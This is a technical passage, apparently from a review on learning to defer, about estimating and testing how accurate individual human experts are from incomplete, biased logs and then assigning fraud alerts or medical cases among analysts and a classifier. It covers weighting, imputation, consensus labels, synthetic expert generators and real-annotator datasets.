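Suppose analyst 4 would get 800 of 1,000 alerts with the same features x right. If a lottery divides the alerts among nine analysts, analyst 4 receives about 111 and gets about 89 right, which is still 80%. The 889 missing answers make the estimate noisier, raising its standard error from 1.3 to 3.8 percentage points, but they don't bias it. The log loss has terms only for recorded answers, so a pooled model can train on a log of randomly assigned alerts unchanged.

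J denotes the analyst who received the case. The model learns P(m_j = y | x, J = j), analyst j's accuracy on the cases that j received. This equals the correctness probability P(m_j = y | x) if, among cases with the same x, who received the case is unrelated to who would get it right, a condition called ignorability. Ignorability holds when assignment depends only on the recorded features, or on those features and a random draw. The model also needs overlap, meaning that every analyst has some chance of receiving every kind of case.

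Alves and colleagues satisfied both conditions by sending each alert to a randomly chosen synthetic analyst. They had 26,100 training records, and would have had 234,900 if all nine analysts had answered every alert.

If only one analyst answered each alert, you can't tell from the log whether two analysts make their mistakes on the same alerts. If each is right 80% of the time, both could be wrong on anything from 0% to 20% of alerts. This overlap matters when deciding whether a second opinion is worth getting, but not when choosing one person per case.

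### When the best analyst gets the hardest cases

Suppose 1,000 alerts have the same recorded features, but half are routine and half are tricky. Analyst A is right on 95% of routine alerts and 80% of tricky ones, while Analyst B is right on 90% and 60%, respectively. A supervisor who knows A is better sends A 400 of the 500 tricky alerts and 100 of the routine ones, and sends B the rest.

| | Routine alerts | Tricky alerts | Accuracy in the log | Accuracy if given all 1,000 |
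|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 95 right of 100 | 320 right of 400 | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Analyst B | 360 right of 400 | 60 right of 100 | 84.0% | 75.0% |

Like the senior analyst in the earlier example, A is better on both kinds of alert but looks worse in the log. A model trained on this log would predict that B is more likely to be right on every alert.

If the log records which alerts were tricky, the bank can add this to x. The model then compares A with B separately on routine and tricky alerts and recovers all four accuracies. It has to be flexible enough to use the new feature, because a model with one fixed accuracy per analyst would still output 0.83 and 0.84.

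Inverse-probability weighting is the other standard repair. It multiplies each record's loss by 1 divided by the probability that this analyst would receive a case of this kind. A had a 0.8 chance of receiving a tricky alert and a 0.2 chance of receiving a routine one, so A's tricky records get a weight of 1.25 and the routine ones a weight of 5. A's weighted accuracy is

(320 × 1.25 + 95 × 5) / (400 × 1.25 + 100 × 5) = 875 / 1,000 = 87.5%.

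The same calculation gives 75% for B. Weighting works because a case that reaches A with probability e counts 1/e times when it does, so on average it counts once. It is useful when the model is too simple to capture every difference between cases, or when the reason for the assignment can't be an input to the model. For example, the old log might contain a supervisor's difficulty rating that the bank no longer collects.

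Weighting makes the estimate noisier. A's 500 weighted records give about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones. If only 1% of routine alerts had gone to A, five records would represent 500 alerts, and a single mistake among them would lower A's estimated accuracy by 10 percentage points.

Neither repair works if the supervisor judged difficulty from paper documents that nobody recorded. All 1,000 alerts then look identical in the data, and because each analyst received half of them, every record gets a weight of 2. The estimates stay at 83% and 84%, and more records of the same kind would make the bank more confident in the wrong ranking.

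A lack of overlap is just as hard to fix. If A had received every tricky alert, B's accuracy on tricky alerts could be anything from 0% to 100%, and B's accuracy on all alerts anything from 45% to 95%. Reweighting would fail because the weight would be 1 divided by zero. A pooled model would still output a number by assuming that tricky alerts affect B much as they affect colleagues, which may be sensible but can't be confirmed from the log.

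### Keeping a small random share

Using a human expertise model to assign cases tends to destroy overlap. Ignorability still holds because the system assigns cases using only recorded features. But if it always sends laundering alerts to analyst 2, nobody else produces new records on laundering. If the model underrated analyst 7 on these alerts, no new records will correct that estimate, as with the analyst whose recovery went unseen.

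The remedy is again to assign a small share of alerts without regard to the estimates, here by lottery. Suppose A and B receive 10,000 alerts like those above, and the bank randomly assigns 5% of them, 250 to each analyst, instead of letting the supervisor choose. The expected accuracy on these alerts is 87.5% for A and 75% for B, with standard errors of about 2 and 3 points. The bank would almost certainly see that A is better, even without a record of which alerts were tricky.

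Random assignment adds few errors here too, five per 1,000 alerts if the randomly chosen analysts are right 10 percentage points less often than the system's choices. The bank can also give the analysts who look best a higher chance of being chosen, provided every analyst keeps some chance and the log stores the probabilities, which the bank will need as weights.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* uses a method that draws each choice from a probability distribution instead of always taking the option that currently looks best.

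A bank may want to exempt some alerts from the lottery because a mistake would be too expensive. If it does, it learns nothing new about how other analysts would handle those alerts.

### Filling in the missing answers

Joint methods that need every expert's answer to every training case can still learn from an incomplete log after filling in the missing answers with artificial ones.

*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for filling in a single expert's missing answers. The method first trains a network on the true labels so that it learns to represent images well. It then trains a small expertise predictor on top of that network, using the few images the expert answered and, through semi-supervised learning, the many the expert did not. The predictor then fills in a right or a wrong answer for each remaining image. Ramgolam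 and colleagues, who later extended the idea to a population of experts, fill in missing answers the same way.

Mozannar and Sontag's method lost little accuracy when most of the expert's answers were missing. On CIFAR-100, it used six answers for each of the 20 groups of images, or 120 answers for 40,000 training images. With two simulated experts, it reached 99.0% and 98.8% of the accuracy it had with complete answers. On chest X-rays read by a real radiologist, it reached 99.1% with 12 answers.

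The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it looks. The predictor's F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed near 0.92 whether it had 8 answers or 500. If a radiologist is right 90% of the time, always predicting that the radiologist is right would also score 0.92. The X-ray predictor may therefore have learned little more than that the radiologist was usually right.

Filling in answers also discards the predicted probabilities. If the predictor gives an analyst a 0.7 chance of being right on every alert, it fills in a right answer every time, and the deferral system is trained on data in which the analyst is never wrong. Drawing a right answer 70% of the time would avoid this. A bank that only wants the correctness probabilities can skip filling in answers, because the expertise predictor is already a human expertise model and the filled-in answers add no new information about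 the analyst.

In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) keep the uncertainty about unknown values by using expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing those values and refitting the model to the guesses. Each expert has a network that predicts their answers, and a gating network chooses who should decide.

- In the E step, the current networks give a probability for each possible missing answer, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and for each possible choice of decision-maker.
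- In the M step, all the networks train on the recorded answers and on these probabilities.

The E step also uses the true label, which shifts its estimates of an expert's missing answers towards that label. The shift is larger for experts the gating network weights more heavily, so the model could overestimate their accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues deleted answers at random and measured accuracy while varying the share of cases left to the classifier. The table shows the accuracy in percent, averaged over all shares, with 70% of the answers deleted.

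| Dataset | No answers missing | Recorded answers only | Filled in by semi-supervised learning | Expectation-maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang tissue images, two pathologists | 89.5 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone, eight annotators | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

Expectation-maximisation did best each time, and on the tissue images it lost only about one point with 70% fewer answers. Filling in missing answers with semi-supervised learning did badly on CIFAR-100 because the simulated experts made random errors, so they didn't answer similarly on similar images.

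On MiceBone, every method did better when some answers were missing than when the answers were complete. Nguyen and colleagues say this happened because some annotators' accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete answers, the system favoured an annotator who then did worse on the test images. Differences like this in the results are as large as most of the differences between methods.

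Their approach needs a separate network for each expert, which makes it hard to scale to a large team. They suggest instead a pooled model, a single network that takes a description of the expert as an input.

In both studies, the available answers were chosen at random. In a real log, an expert's answers are missing for the cases the supervisor assigned to someone else. This can skew the sample, and a model trained on a skewed sample will fill the gaps with skewed answers.

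### Choosing whom to ask

A hospital starting from scratch can decide which expert answers to collect. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025), the true labels are known and each expert's answer costs money. For every case, the method picks one expert at random and asks that expert with probability p. It sets p by comparing the deferral rules that still fit the data. If they all score this expert about equally on this case, the answer would hardly help choose among them, so p is low.

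The method then applies inverse-probability weighting to the answers it collects. With nine experts and p = 0.3, an expert's answer has a 1/9 × 0.3 = 1/30 chance of entering the data, so each collected answer counts 30 times. Because these probabilities are known exactly, the weighting keeps the estimated loss unbiased.

Across ten datasets, the method matched the accuracy of a system that used every expert's answer on every case. The method used 35% to 40% as many answers on tasks with two classes and less than 30% as many on tasks with more classes. Each dataset had one synthetic expert per class, who was always right on that class and guessed on the rest.

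Much of this reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case. That halves the number of questions when there are two experts, and cuts it to 4% when there are 26, as in one of the datasets. On the two-class tasks, choosing when to ask required 20% to 30% fewer questions than getting one answer for every case. So a bank whose log already has one randomly assigned answer per alert has most of the benefit.

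### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

So far the log has shown whether each answer was right. But the bank may find out whether an applicant was a fraudster only if the analyst accepts the application, because otherwise the account never opens.

Suppose two analysts each receive 1,000 random alerts, of which 100 are fraudulent:

| | Frauds accepted | Legitimate accepted | Refused | Accuracy on accepted cases | True accuracy |
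|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict analyst | 10 | 450 | 540 | 97.8% | 54% |
| Lenient analyst | 40 | 810 | 150 | 95.3% | 87% |

A model trained only on the known outcomes would rate the strict analyst higher, because the 450 customers that analyst wrongly refused are missing from the data. Weighting can't correct this, since the outcome of a refused application has no chance of being observed.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison. Let F be the unknown number of frauds in each caseload. The strict analyst accepted 10 frauds and refused the other F − 10, which gives 450 + F − 10 = F + 440 right answers. The lenient analyst has 810 + F − 40 = F + 770. The lenient analyst is ahead by 330 right answers per 1,000 alerts, or 33 percentage points, whatever F is. The same method can compare the classifier with the analysts if the classifier also decides a random share of the alerts on its own.

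This ranks the analysts but doesn't give either one's probability of being right, which depends on F. To find F, the bank has to investigate a random sample of the refused applications, or accept a few it would normally refuse and bear the losses.

Missing outcomes distort testing as well as training. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore warn that leaving out unlabeled cases can bias a classifier's measured performance, especially when a label's chance of being missing depends on its value. They instead fill in the missing labels many times, which gives a range of plausible values for measures such as ROC-AUC.

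### Consensus in place of truth

In some fields, the correct answer is never established. A medical image, for example, may have no definitive label because nobody examined the tissue, as Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*. They train on consensus labels and keep only those with a confidence above 0.5. A method called CROWDLAB produces these labels by combining several experts' answers with a classifier's predictions.

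The classic way to build a consensus is the Dawid–Skene model, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 for doctors who disagree about patients. It estimates the truth and the confusion matrices together, again by expectation-maximisation. The E step works out how likely each alert is to be fraudulent, given the answers and the current confusion matrices:

P(fraud | answers) ∝ π × Π_j P(m_j | fraud),

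where π is the estimated share of fraud and the product runs over everyone who answered. The same expression for "legitimate" uses 1 − π, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities. The M step then recalculates π and the confusion matrices, counting each alert as partly fraudulent and partly legitimate in these proportions.

Suppose analysts A, B and C answer the same ten alerts. The first estimate of the probability that an alert is fraud is the share of analysts who answered "fraud".

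| Answers of A, B, C | Alerts | First guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| fraud, fraud, fraud | 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| fraud, fraud, legitimate | 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| legitimate, legitimate, fraud | 2 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| legitimate, legitimate, legitimate | 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The first guesses add up to 3 + 1.33 + 0.67 + 0 = 5 frauds, so π = 0.5. A answered "fraud" on the first two groups, which contain 4.33 of these 5 frauds, so A's estimated rate of catching fraud is 4.33/5 = 0.87. B's is the same, and C's is 3.67/5 = 0.73. Each expert's estimated rate of recognizing legitimate applications equals their rate of catching fraud because the example is symmetrical.

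For the alerts that A and B called fraudulent and C called legitimate, the odds of fraud are (0.87/0.13)² × (0.27/0.73), or about 15 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. Repeating the M step with the new probabilities raises the estimates for A and B to 0.97 and lowers the estimate for C to 0.62. After more rounds, the estimates settle at 1 for A and B and 0.6 for C.

The method can also favour a minority answer. If one analyst is known to be 95% accurate and two others 60% each, and both of them disagree with the first, the odds that the first is right are 19 to 2.25, or a probability of 0.89.

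Dawid and Skene's model needs several answers to the same case, so it can't be used on a log with one answer per case. Without a second answer or other evidence about the truth, we can't tell whether an analyst who refuses half of all applications is very accurate or deciding at random.

### Errors that experts share

The formula multiplies the analysts' probabilities together, so it assumes their errors are independent once the truth is known. In the example, A and B gave identical answers, and the method treated this as strong evidence that both were right.

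But if the same person taught A and B the same mistaken rule, C could be right on all four disputed alerts. A and B would then be 60% accurate and C 100%, the reverse of the estimates, yet the ten rows of the log would be the same. Adding more analysts with the same training would increase the method's confidence in the wrong answer. Showing everyone the same fraud score has a similar effect if they tend to follow it when it is wrong.

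Some studies use a machine-learning model to estimate the missing true labels. According to *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024), if all the human labels have the same bias, the model's predictions are skewed too, and so is any judgement of the people based on them. The system in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) learns from combined human answers instead of true labels, starting from a rough indication of which expert suits which case. The system's accuracy was low when that indication gave no information about which experts were accurate.

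### Using a little verified truth

Geva and Saar-Tsechansky's *Who Is a Better Decision Maker?* ranks experts using only records of their past decisions, without verified correct answers, because asking colleagues to re-examine the cases is often too expensive. Dong and colleagues later added a small number of verified cases to the long history of unverified ones, and estimated each person's accuracy instead of ranking people. Their method did better than existing alternatives on real workers' decisions and on partly simulated data, with varying numbers of verified cases.

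A simple calculation can combine the two kinds of record. Suppose an analyst agreed with the classifier on 90% of 2,900 alerts, and the bank thoroughly investigates a random 100 of the 2,900. On those 100, the analyst agreed 92 times but was right only 84 times, so agreement overstated accuracy by 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from the 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 82%.

The 100 verified alerts alone would have given an estimate of 84%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If the analyst's agreement with the classifier differed from the analyst's correctness on ten of those alerts, the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, about what 140 verified alerts would give without the history. Unlike a consensus, the combined estimate remains unbiased even if the analyst and the classifier make the same mistakes.

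The bank has to choose at random which alerts to verify. If it investigated only those on which experts disagree, it would never check the ones on which they all give the same wrong answer.

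## Testing the predictions

To test a human expertise model, a bank needs answers that weren't used to train it. If several analysts answered the same alert, their answers should all go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model can learn from one analyst's mistake that the alert is hard, which it couldn't do with a new alert. The test alerts should also be more recent than the training alerts, because fraud changes over time.

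A fair test checks four things:

- The model predicts better than each expert's plain average accuracy.
- For a given expert, it gives higher probabilities to the cases that this expert gets right.
- For a given case, it gives higher probabilities to the experts who get that case right.
- Its probabilities match the observed frequencies for each person.

### Beating the average

The simplest baseline gives every case the same probability, which is the expert's accuracy in the training records. For an analyst who is right 80% of the time, it always predicts 0.80 and has a log loss of 0.500. A model with a log loss of 0.52 on this analyst's answers does better than always predicting 0.50, which has a log loss of 0.69, but worse than the baseline. If the analyst has a short record, the baseline should use the partially pooled average, or it will be too easy to beat.

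Two other baseline models help to explain where an improvement comes from. The first ignores which expert is judging the alert, but it can learn which alerts are hard. The second adds a constant for each expert, so it can also learn which experts are good overall. If a more complex model does no better than the second, the comparison gives no evidence that it can identify any expert's speciality.

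Herde and colleagues compared two models of ten simulated annotators on CIFAR-10. The log loss was 0.646 for the model with one fixed accuracy per annotator and 0.557 for the model in which accuracy varied with the image.

### Ranking cases and ranking people

A model can have a good ROC-AUC even if it has learned only which experts are strong. Suppose two analysts answer the same 100 alerts, 50 easy and 50 hard. The strong analyst gets 49 easy and 41 hard ones right, and the weak analyst gets 40 easy and 20 hard ones right. The table gives the ROC-AUC of three models. The first uses only the analyst's overall accuracy, the second uses only the kind of alert, and the third uses the true probability for each analyst on each kind. The last row covers only alerts that exactly one analyst got right, and assumes that the analysts' errors are independent within each kind of alert.

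| Answers compared | Analyst only | Kind of alert only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's together | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Strong analyst's | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Weak analyst's | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The two analysts' on the same alert | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The first two models look about equally good on everyone's answers together (the top row). Reporting only that row would hide that the first model can't help decide which alerts the strong analyst should see, and that the second can't help choose between the analysts.

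Alves and colleagues avoid part of this problem by averaging each analyst's ROC-AUC, and Herde and colleagues by using balanced accuracy. Neither measure tests the last row of the table, although choosing between people is the main reason to model a whole team.

Checking that row directly requires at least two people's answers to the same case. A bank with only one answer per alert can check it indirectly if it assigned the alerts to analysts at random. Suppose it randomly divides 9,000 test alerts among nine analysts. About 1,000 will go to the analyst whom the model ranks first for that alert, and about 1,000 will go to the analyst with the best overall accuracy. If the analysts answered 88% of the first group and 85% of the second correctly, choosing an analyst for each alert gains about 3 percentage points over always choosing the best overall analyst. The standard error of that difference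 is about 1.5 points, so the bank would want more alerts before relying on the result.

### Calibration with few answers

With only ten answers per bin, even a perfectly calibrated model can have an expected calibration error of about 0.10. With 2,000 answers in five bins, the error would be about 0.016. To tell whether a gap of 5 percentage points in one bin is real, the bank needs roughly 250 answers in that bin.

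One remedy is to simulate right and wrong answers from the model's own probabilities many times and calculate the error each time. If the measured error is no larger than most of the simulated ones, the test has found no evidence of miscalibration. Another is to replace the bins with a line,

log-odds of being right = s + t × (model's score),

fitted to each analyst's test answers. A calibrated model has s = 0 and t = 1. A value of t below 1 means that the model's scores are too extreme. With only two numbers to estimate per analyst, the bank can also partially pool them across the team.

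Unreliable "true" labels cause a different problem, which more answers don't solve. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* explains that when there are more positive labels than a model predicts, the model's probabilities may be too low or the annotators may say "yes" too readily. Adjusting the model to match the annotators can worsen its calibration against the truth.

An evaluator who knows the annotators' error rates can correct for them. Suppose the people who check alerts label 80% of frauds and 10% of legitimate applications as fraud. The bank can replace each "fraud" label with (1 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 1.29 and each "legitimate" label with (0 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = −0.14. These values average 1 over frauds and 0 over legitimate applications, so calibration estimates based on them are right on average. To measure an analyst's correctness with these values, the bank also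 has to assume that the checkers' errors are unrelated to the analyst's.

### The ceiling set by random error

In the table above, even the true probabilities reach an ROC-AUC of only 0.72 for the strong analyst, because nothing in the features indicates which nine of the 50 hard alerts this analyst will get wrong. Always predicting 0.90 gives a log loss of 0.325, and the true probabilities reduce it only to 0.285. That 12% improvement is the most any model could achieve here.

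We can calculate the best achievable log loss when the experts are simulated. In the CIFAR-10 test by Herde and colleagues, four of the ten annotators were right with probability 0.95 or 0.05, depending on the image or the person. For the other six, the probability of being right was drawn at random between 0.1 and 1 for each group of similar images. A model that output these true probabilities would have a log loss of roughly 0.40, so the drop from 0.646 to 0.557 closed a little over a third of the gap between 0.646 and the best achievable loss.

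For real people, the best score a model could reach is unknown, but giving them some cases twice helps to estimate it. The Brier score is convenient for this. It is the average of (q − c)², where q is the predicted probability that the expert is right, and c is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not. If an expert has probability a of being right on a case, the best prediction is a, and its expected Brier score is a(1 − a). The expert has a 2a(1 − a) chance of being right on one attempt and wrong on the other. So half the share of repeated cases with mixed results estimates the lowest Brier score any model could reach.

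For example, suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time, and is right once and wrong once on 20% of the alerts shown twice. Always predicting 0.80 gives a Brier score of 0.16, and no model can get below about 0.10. If the analyst remembers some alerts from the first time, the results will look too consistent and the estimated limit will be too low. A model may also fail to reach the limit because the analyst uses information that isn't in x.

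### Synthetic experts

Most tests use synthetic experts, because answers from real experts are expensive and each new method seems to need more of them. The simplest synthetic expert is always right on some classes. On the rest, Mozannar and Sontag's expert guesses, while Ramgolam and colleagues' is always wrong. Liu and colleagues gave their synthetic dog experts separate or overlapping sets of breeds and varied their accuracy.

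Herde and colleagues simulated a wider mix of annotators. Some specialized in certain classes or clusters of similar images, some guessed at random, and some were deliberately wrong 95% of the time. In some tests, the researchers added exact copies of an annotator to imitate people who make the same mistakes.

Another approach is to train a second classifier and treat it as the expert. Madras and colleagues did this, giving the second classifier extra features to represent information that only the person has. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) objects that the simulated expert and the first classifier learn in the same way from mostly the same data, so they may agree far more than a person and a classifier would.

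Their alternative, which the later fraud experiments also use, starts from the true label and flips it with a probability that depends on the features:

P(m = 1 | y = 0, x) = σ(β₀ − αS)

P(m = 0 | y = 1, x) = σ(β₁ + αS)

S = (w·x + w_M M(x)) / √(w·w + w_M²)

The first line is the probability of a false alarm and the second the probability of a missed fraud. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameters work as follows:

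- β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic rates of false alarms and missed frauds.
- w holds a weight for each feature. In the 2024 experiments, each ordinary feature has a 70% chance of a weight of zero, and otherwise gets a random weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The applicant's age always has a weight close to −1.
- M(x) is a rescaled version of the fraud score from the screening model, and w_M is the analyst's weight on it. This weight averages −2, so a high score makes the analyst more likely to answer "fraud".
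- α controls how much the features and the score matter overall, and is about 4. At zero, the analyst would have the same two error rates on every alert. At a very large value, the analyst would make the same decision every time they saw the same alert.

Dividing by the square root means that doubling all the weights changes nothing, so α alone controls the strength of the effect.

Suppose an analyst has β₀ = β₁ = −1 and α = 4, and considers only the score. In FiFAR, M is 0 at the threshold for raising an alert and 0.5 at the highest possible score. At the threshold, the analyst has a 27% chance of refusing a legitimate application and a 27% chance of accepting a fraudulent one. At the highest score, those chances are 73% and 5%.

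To choose β₀ and β₁, Alves and colleagues first draw a target cost for each analyst from a distribution centred on the classifier's cost. They then pick a random rate of missed fraud and calculate the false alarm rate that gives the target cost. This design makes the analysts about as good as the classifier, so there is plenty to gain from dividing the alerts well between them. A real team might be much better or much worse than its classifier.

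Under the formula, the log-odds of answering "fraud" are −β₁ − αS for a fraudulent application and β₀ − αS for a legitimate one. The difference, −β₀ − β₁, is the same on every alert, so the features change how readily an analyst answers "fraud" but not how well the analyst tells fraud from legitimate applications. A real specialist might be better on laundering alerts than on other alerts both at catching fraud and at clearing honest customers, but none of these analysts can be. Their accuracy still varies, mainly because most alerts are legitimate and an analyst who leans towards "legitimate" gets more of those right.

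### FiFAR and OpenL2D

FiFAR, the Financial Fraud Alert Review dataset, uses this formula to generate the answers of 50 synthetic analysts. They belong to four groups:

- Standard analysts use the screening model's score and about twelve features on average.
- Model-agreeing analysts rely heavily on the score.
- Sparse analysts use fewer features.
- Unfair analysts are more likely to refuse older customers who are legitimate.

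The dataset also limits how many alerts each analyst can take, with settings for absences and uneven workloads. A version of the training data has one analyst's answer per alert. The test data includes every analyst's answer, because an assignment system might choose any analyst.

Alves and colleagues trained a human expertise model on these data to predict each analyst's false alarms and missed frauds, and used it to assign alerts to analysts. They compared this with assigning alerts at random. The table shows the loss, measured in missed frauds, when the system could send up to half of each batch of 5,000 applications to analysts. Without any analysts, the loss was 918.

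| Analysts available | Random assignment | Assignment with the expertise model |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 750 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing | 814 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 737 |
| Unfair | 712 | 682 |

The expertise model improved results for three of the groups but worsened them for standard analysts and for the full team. A test on sparse analysts alone would have made the method look effective. Alves and colleagues suggest that the three groups are easier to model because one feature dominates their decisions or they use fewer features. They also suspect that the training data contained too few frauds for good estimates.

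OpenL2D, which the same group released in 2025, turns the generator into a general framework. Researchers can use it to create teams and set their accuracy, dependence on features and workload.

### Tests that match the generator

A test with synthetic experts favours models that make the same assumptions as the process that generated the experts. If experts are perfect on some classes and guess on others, a confusion matrix describes them completely, and a method that stores one accuracy per class will perform very well. Herde and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network to find clusters of similar images and then used the same type of network to learn from the annotators, which may have made the clusters easier to learn.

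The fraud formula also gives some models an advantage. For a given true label, the log-odds of an error are a weighted sum of the rescaled features, with separate weights for each analyst. The logistic model with full interaction from an earlier section has nearly the same form, while boosted trees have to approximate each slope with a series of steps. Each feature also moves the error rate in only one direction. Alves and colleagues warn that this could exaggerate bias against a group of customers if a heavily weighted feature correlates with membership of that group.

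The formula probably puts pooled models at a disadvantage. It draws most of the weights independently for each analyst, so one analyst's habits don't help predict another's, apart from a shared tendency to follow the score and to be harsher on older applicants. Real analysts who trained together would have more in common, so pooling could help more than these experiments show.

A sensible precaution is to test with several generators that make different assumptions and see whether the same model still performs best. One generator should produce experts with no specialities, because a model that finds specialities in that generator's data is fitting noise.

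Some newer generators simulate other parts of the work. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates users with different levels of expertise who accept or override an AI's recommendation, and records the AI's confidence and the reason for each override. This adds realistic detail, but a model can still do well by matching the rules Kesgin wrote.

### Answers from real people

The table lists the main datasets in which real people's answers can be compared with a reference label.

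| Dataset | Task | People | Answers per person | Answers per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Name the object in a small photograph | 2,571 | 200 | 51 |
| ImageNet-16H | Name the object in a distorted photograph | 145 | About 200 | About 6 |
| NIH chest X-rays | Find airspace opacity | 22 | At most 4,374 | At most 22 |
| Hate speech | Judge whether a tweet is hateful or offensive | 170 | 87 | 10 |
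| dopanim | Tell apart similar animals | 20 | 2,602 | 5 |

CIFAR-10H is good for measuring how hard each image is and for checking whether a model ranks people correctly on the same image. It is poor for finding anyone's specialities, because people were right 94.9% of the time and a typical person made only about ten mistakes in 200 answers, or one per class. Some of these mistakes also have little to do with skill. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* reports nine people who passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of the session.

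ImageNet-16H has about as many answers per person, but its distorted images are harder to classify, so each person's record contains more mistakes to learn from. It is less useful for comparing people on the same image because each image has about six answers.

An advantage of the chest X-rays is that professionals read them. A separate panel of three radiologists provided the reference labels, so "right" means agreeing with that panel. Alves and colleagues consider the 4,374 images too few. Collab-CXR, described earlier, has ten times as many radiologists, but most read only 60 cases each.

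The hate-speech data have enough answers per tweet to compare people, but 87 answers per person are too few to show how someone's accuracy depends on the text. It is also debatable whether disagreeing with the reference label is a mistake. When Alves and colleagues published FiFAR in 2023, these tweets and the NIH X-rays were the only public datasets they knew of that had answers from real people and were suitable for training a system to assign cases among several experts.

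The animal dataset, dopanim, is the best of the five for studying individuals. Each person gave about 170 answers per species and got roughly a third of them wrong. Herde and colleagues also gave some people extra tutorials on particular groups of animals, so some annotators probably have real specialities. But the annotators were student assistants, and there were only 20 of them, which is too few to test predictions for newcomers.

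Many other popular datasets have no individual human answers. HAM10000, the collection of skin lesion images, is one, so Bary and colleagues had to simulate the dermatologists.

### Few scores for real people

It is hard to say how well any model predicts whether a particular real person will be right, because studies that use answers from real people often measure something else. Montreuil and colleagues used real annotators from CIFAR-10H but evaluated the combined system. The dopanim study evaluated classifiers trained on people's answers. In earlier work, Herde and colleagues scored predictions of whether each annotator would be correct, but only for simulated annotators. Their two datasets with real people, on music genres and photographs, had no human answers for the test cases.

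Hemmer and colleagues are an exception, but as explained earlier, their predictor may have learned little more than that their radiologist was usually right. Its score therefore doesn't show that it beats the expert's average, which is only the first requirement of a fair test.

A better test could use existing data by holding back a fifth of the annotated images in dopanim, which would leave about 2,080 training answers and 520 test answers per person. With five answers per image and an overall accuracy of 67%, many images would have both right and wrong answers, so the test could compare predictions across people for the same image as well as across images for the same person. Estimates of each person's calibration would still be imprecise, because in five bins of about 100 answers, chance alone would typically move the share of right answers in a bin by 4 or 5 percentage points.

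## Using the predictions to assign cases

For a single case, the best choice is whoever is most likely to be right. But if a bank applies this rule to a whole day's alerts, an analyst who is slightly more accurate than the classifier and every colleague on every kind of alert would get all of them. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical.

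If the best analyst can take only some of the alerts, the bank has to decide which. Leitão and colleagues suggest the hardest ones, where others are most likely to err. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the choice should depend on the size of the analyst's advantage over colleagues, which isn't always largest on the hardest cases. Suppose the best analyst has a 0.55 chance of being right on a very hard alert and a colleague has 0.50. On a moderately hard alert, their chances are 0.95 and 0.75. Giving the best analyst the very hard alert and the colleague the moderate one yields 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.30 right answers on average, while swapping them yields 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45.

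### Planning a batch together

An earlier example showed that assigning alerts one at a time can waste the best analyst's time. Suppose A and B can again take one alert each, with these probabilities of being right:

| | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Analyst B | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the system assigns the alerts in order, A gets the first and B gets the second, for an expected total of 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 correct decisions. If it plans both together, it swaps them, for 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. Using A instead of B on the first alert gains 0.05 on that alert but loses 0.30 on the second. If the alerts had arrived in the opposite order, the simple system would have produced the better assignment by luck.

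Alves and colleagues plan a whole batch of alerts at once. Each alert i has several options: accept the application automatically, reject it automatically, or send it to one of the analysts. Let q_ia be the estimated probability that option a gives the right answer, and let z_ia be 1 if the system chooses that option and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

maximise Σ_i Σ_a q_ia z_ia

subject to

Σ_a z_ia = 1 for every alert i,

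Σ_i z_ij = H_j for every analyst j.

The published formula has "arg min", but the text describes a maximisation, and minimising would pick the worst plan. The first constraint assigns each alert to exactly one decision-maker, and the second assigns exactly H_j alerts to analyst j. A bank can replace the equals sign in the second constraint with ≤, so that H_j becomes an upper limit and the classifier can keep alerts it would handle better.

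A batch covers a fixed period, such as a working day, because a plan that balances the workload over a month could still overload someone on a single day. The workload limits apply only at this stage, so the bank doesn't have to retrain either model when an analyst is off sick.

Alves and colleagues solved the problem with CP-SAT, a free solver from Google, and found no significant improvement from running it beyond 60 seconds. With only these two constraints, the task is known in operations research as a transportation problem, and ordinary linear programming can solve it exactly. The problem gets harder if some alerts take five minutes and others an hour, because the bank must then limit each analyst's minutes instead of the number of alerts. A general solver such as CP-SAT can handle that version too.

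### A price on each analyst's time

Alerts can't always wait for a batch. Wu and colleagues show that when each expert has to take a fixed long-run share of the cases, the best rule gives each case to the expert with the highest value of

P(m_j = y | x) − λ_j,

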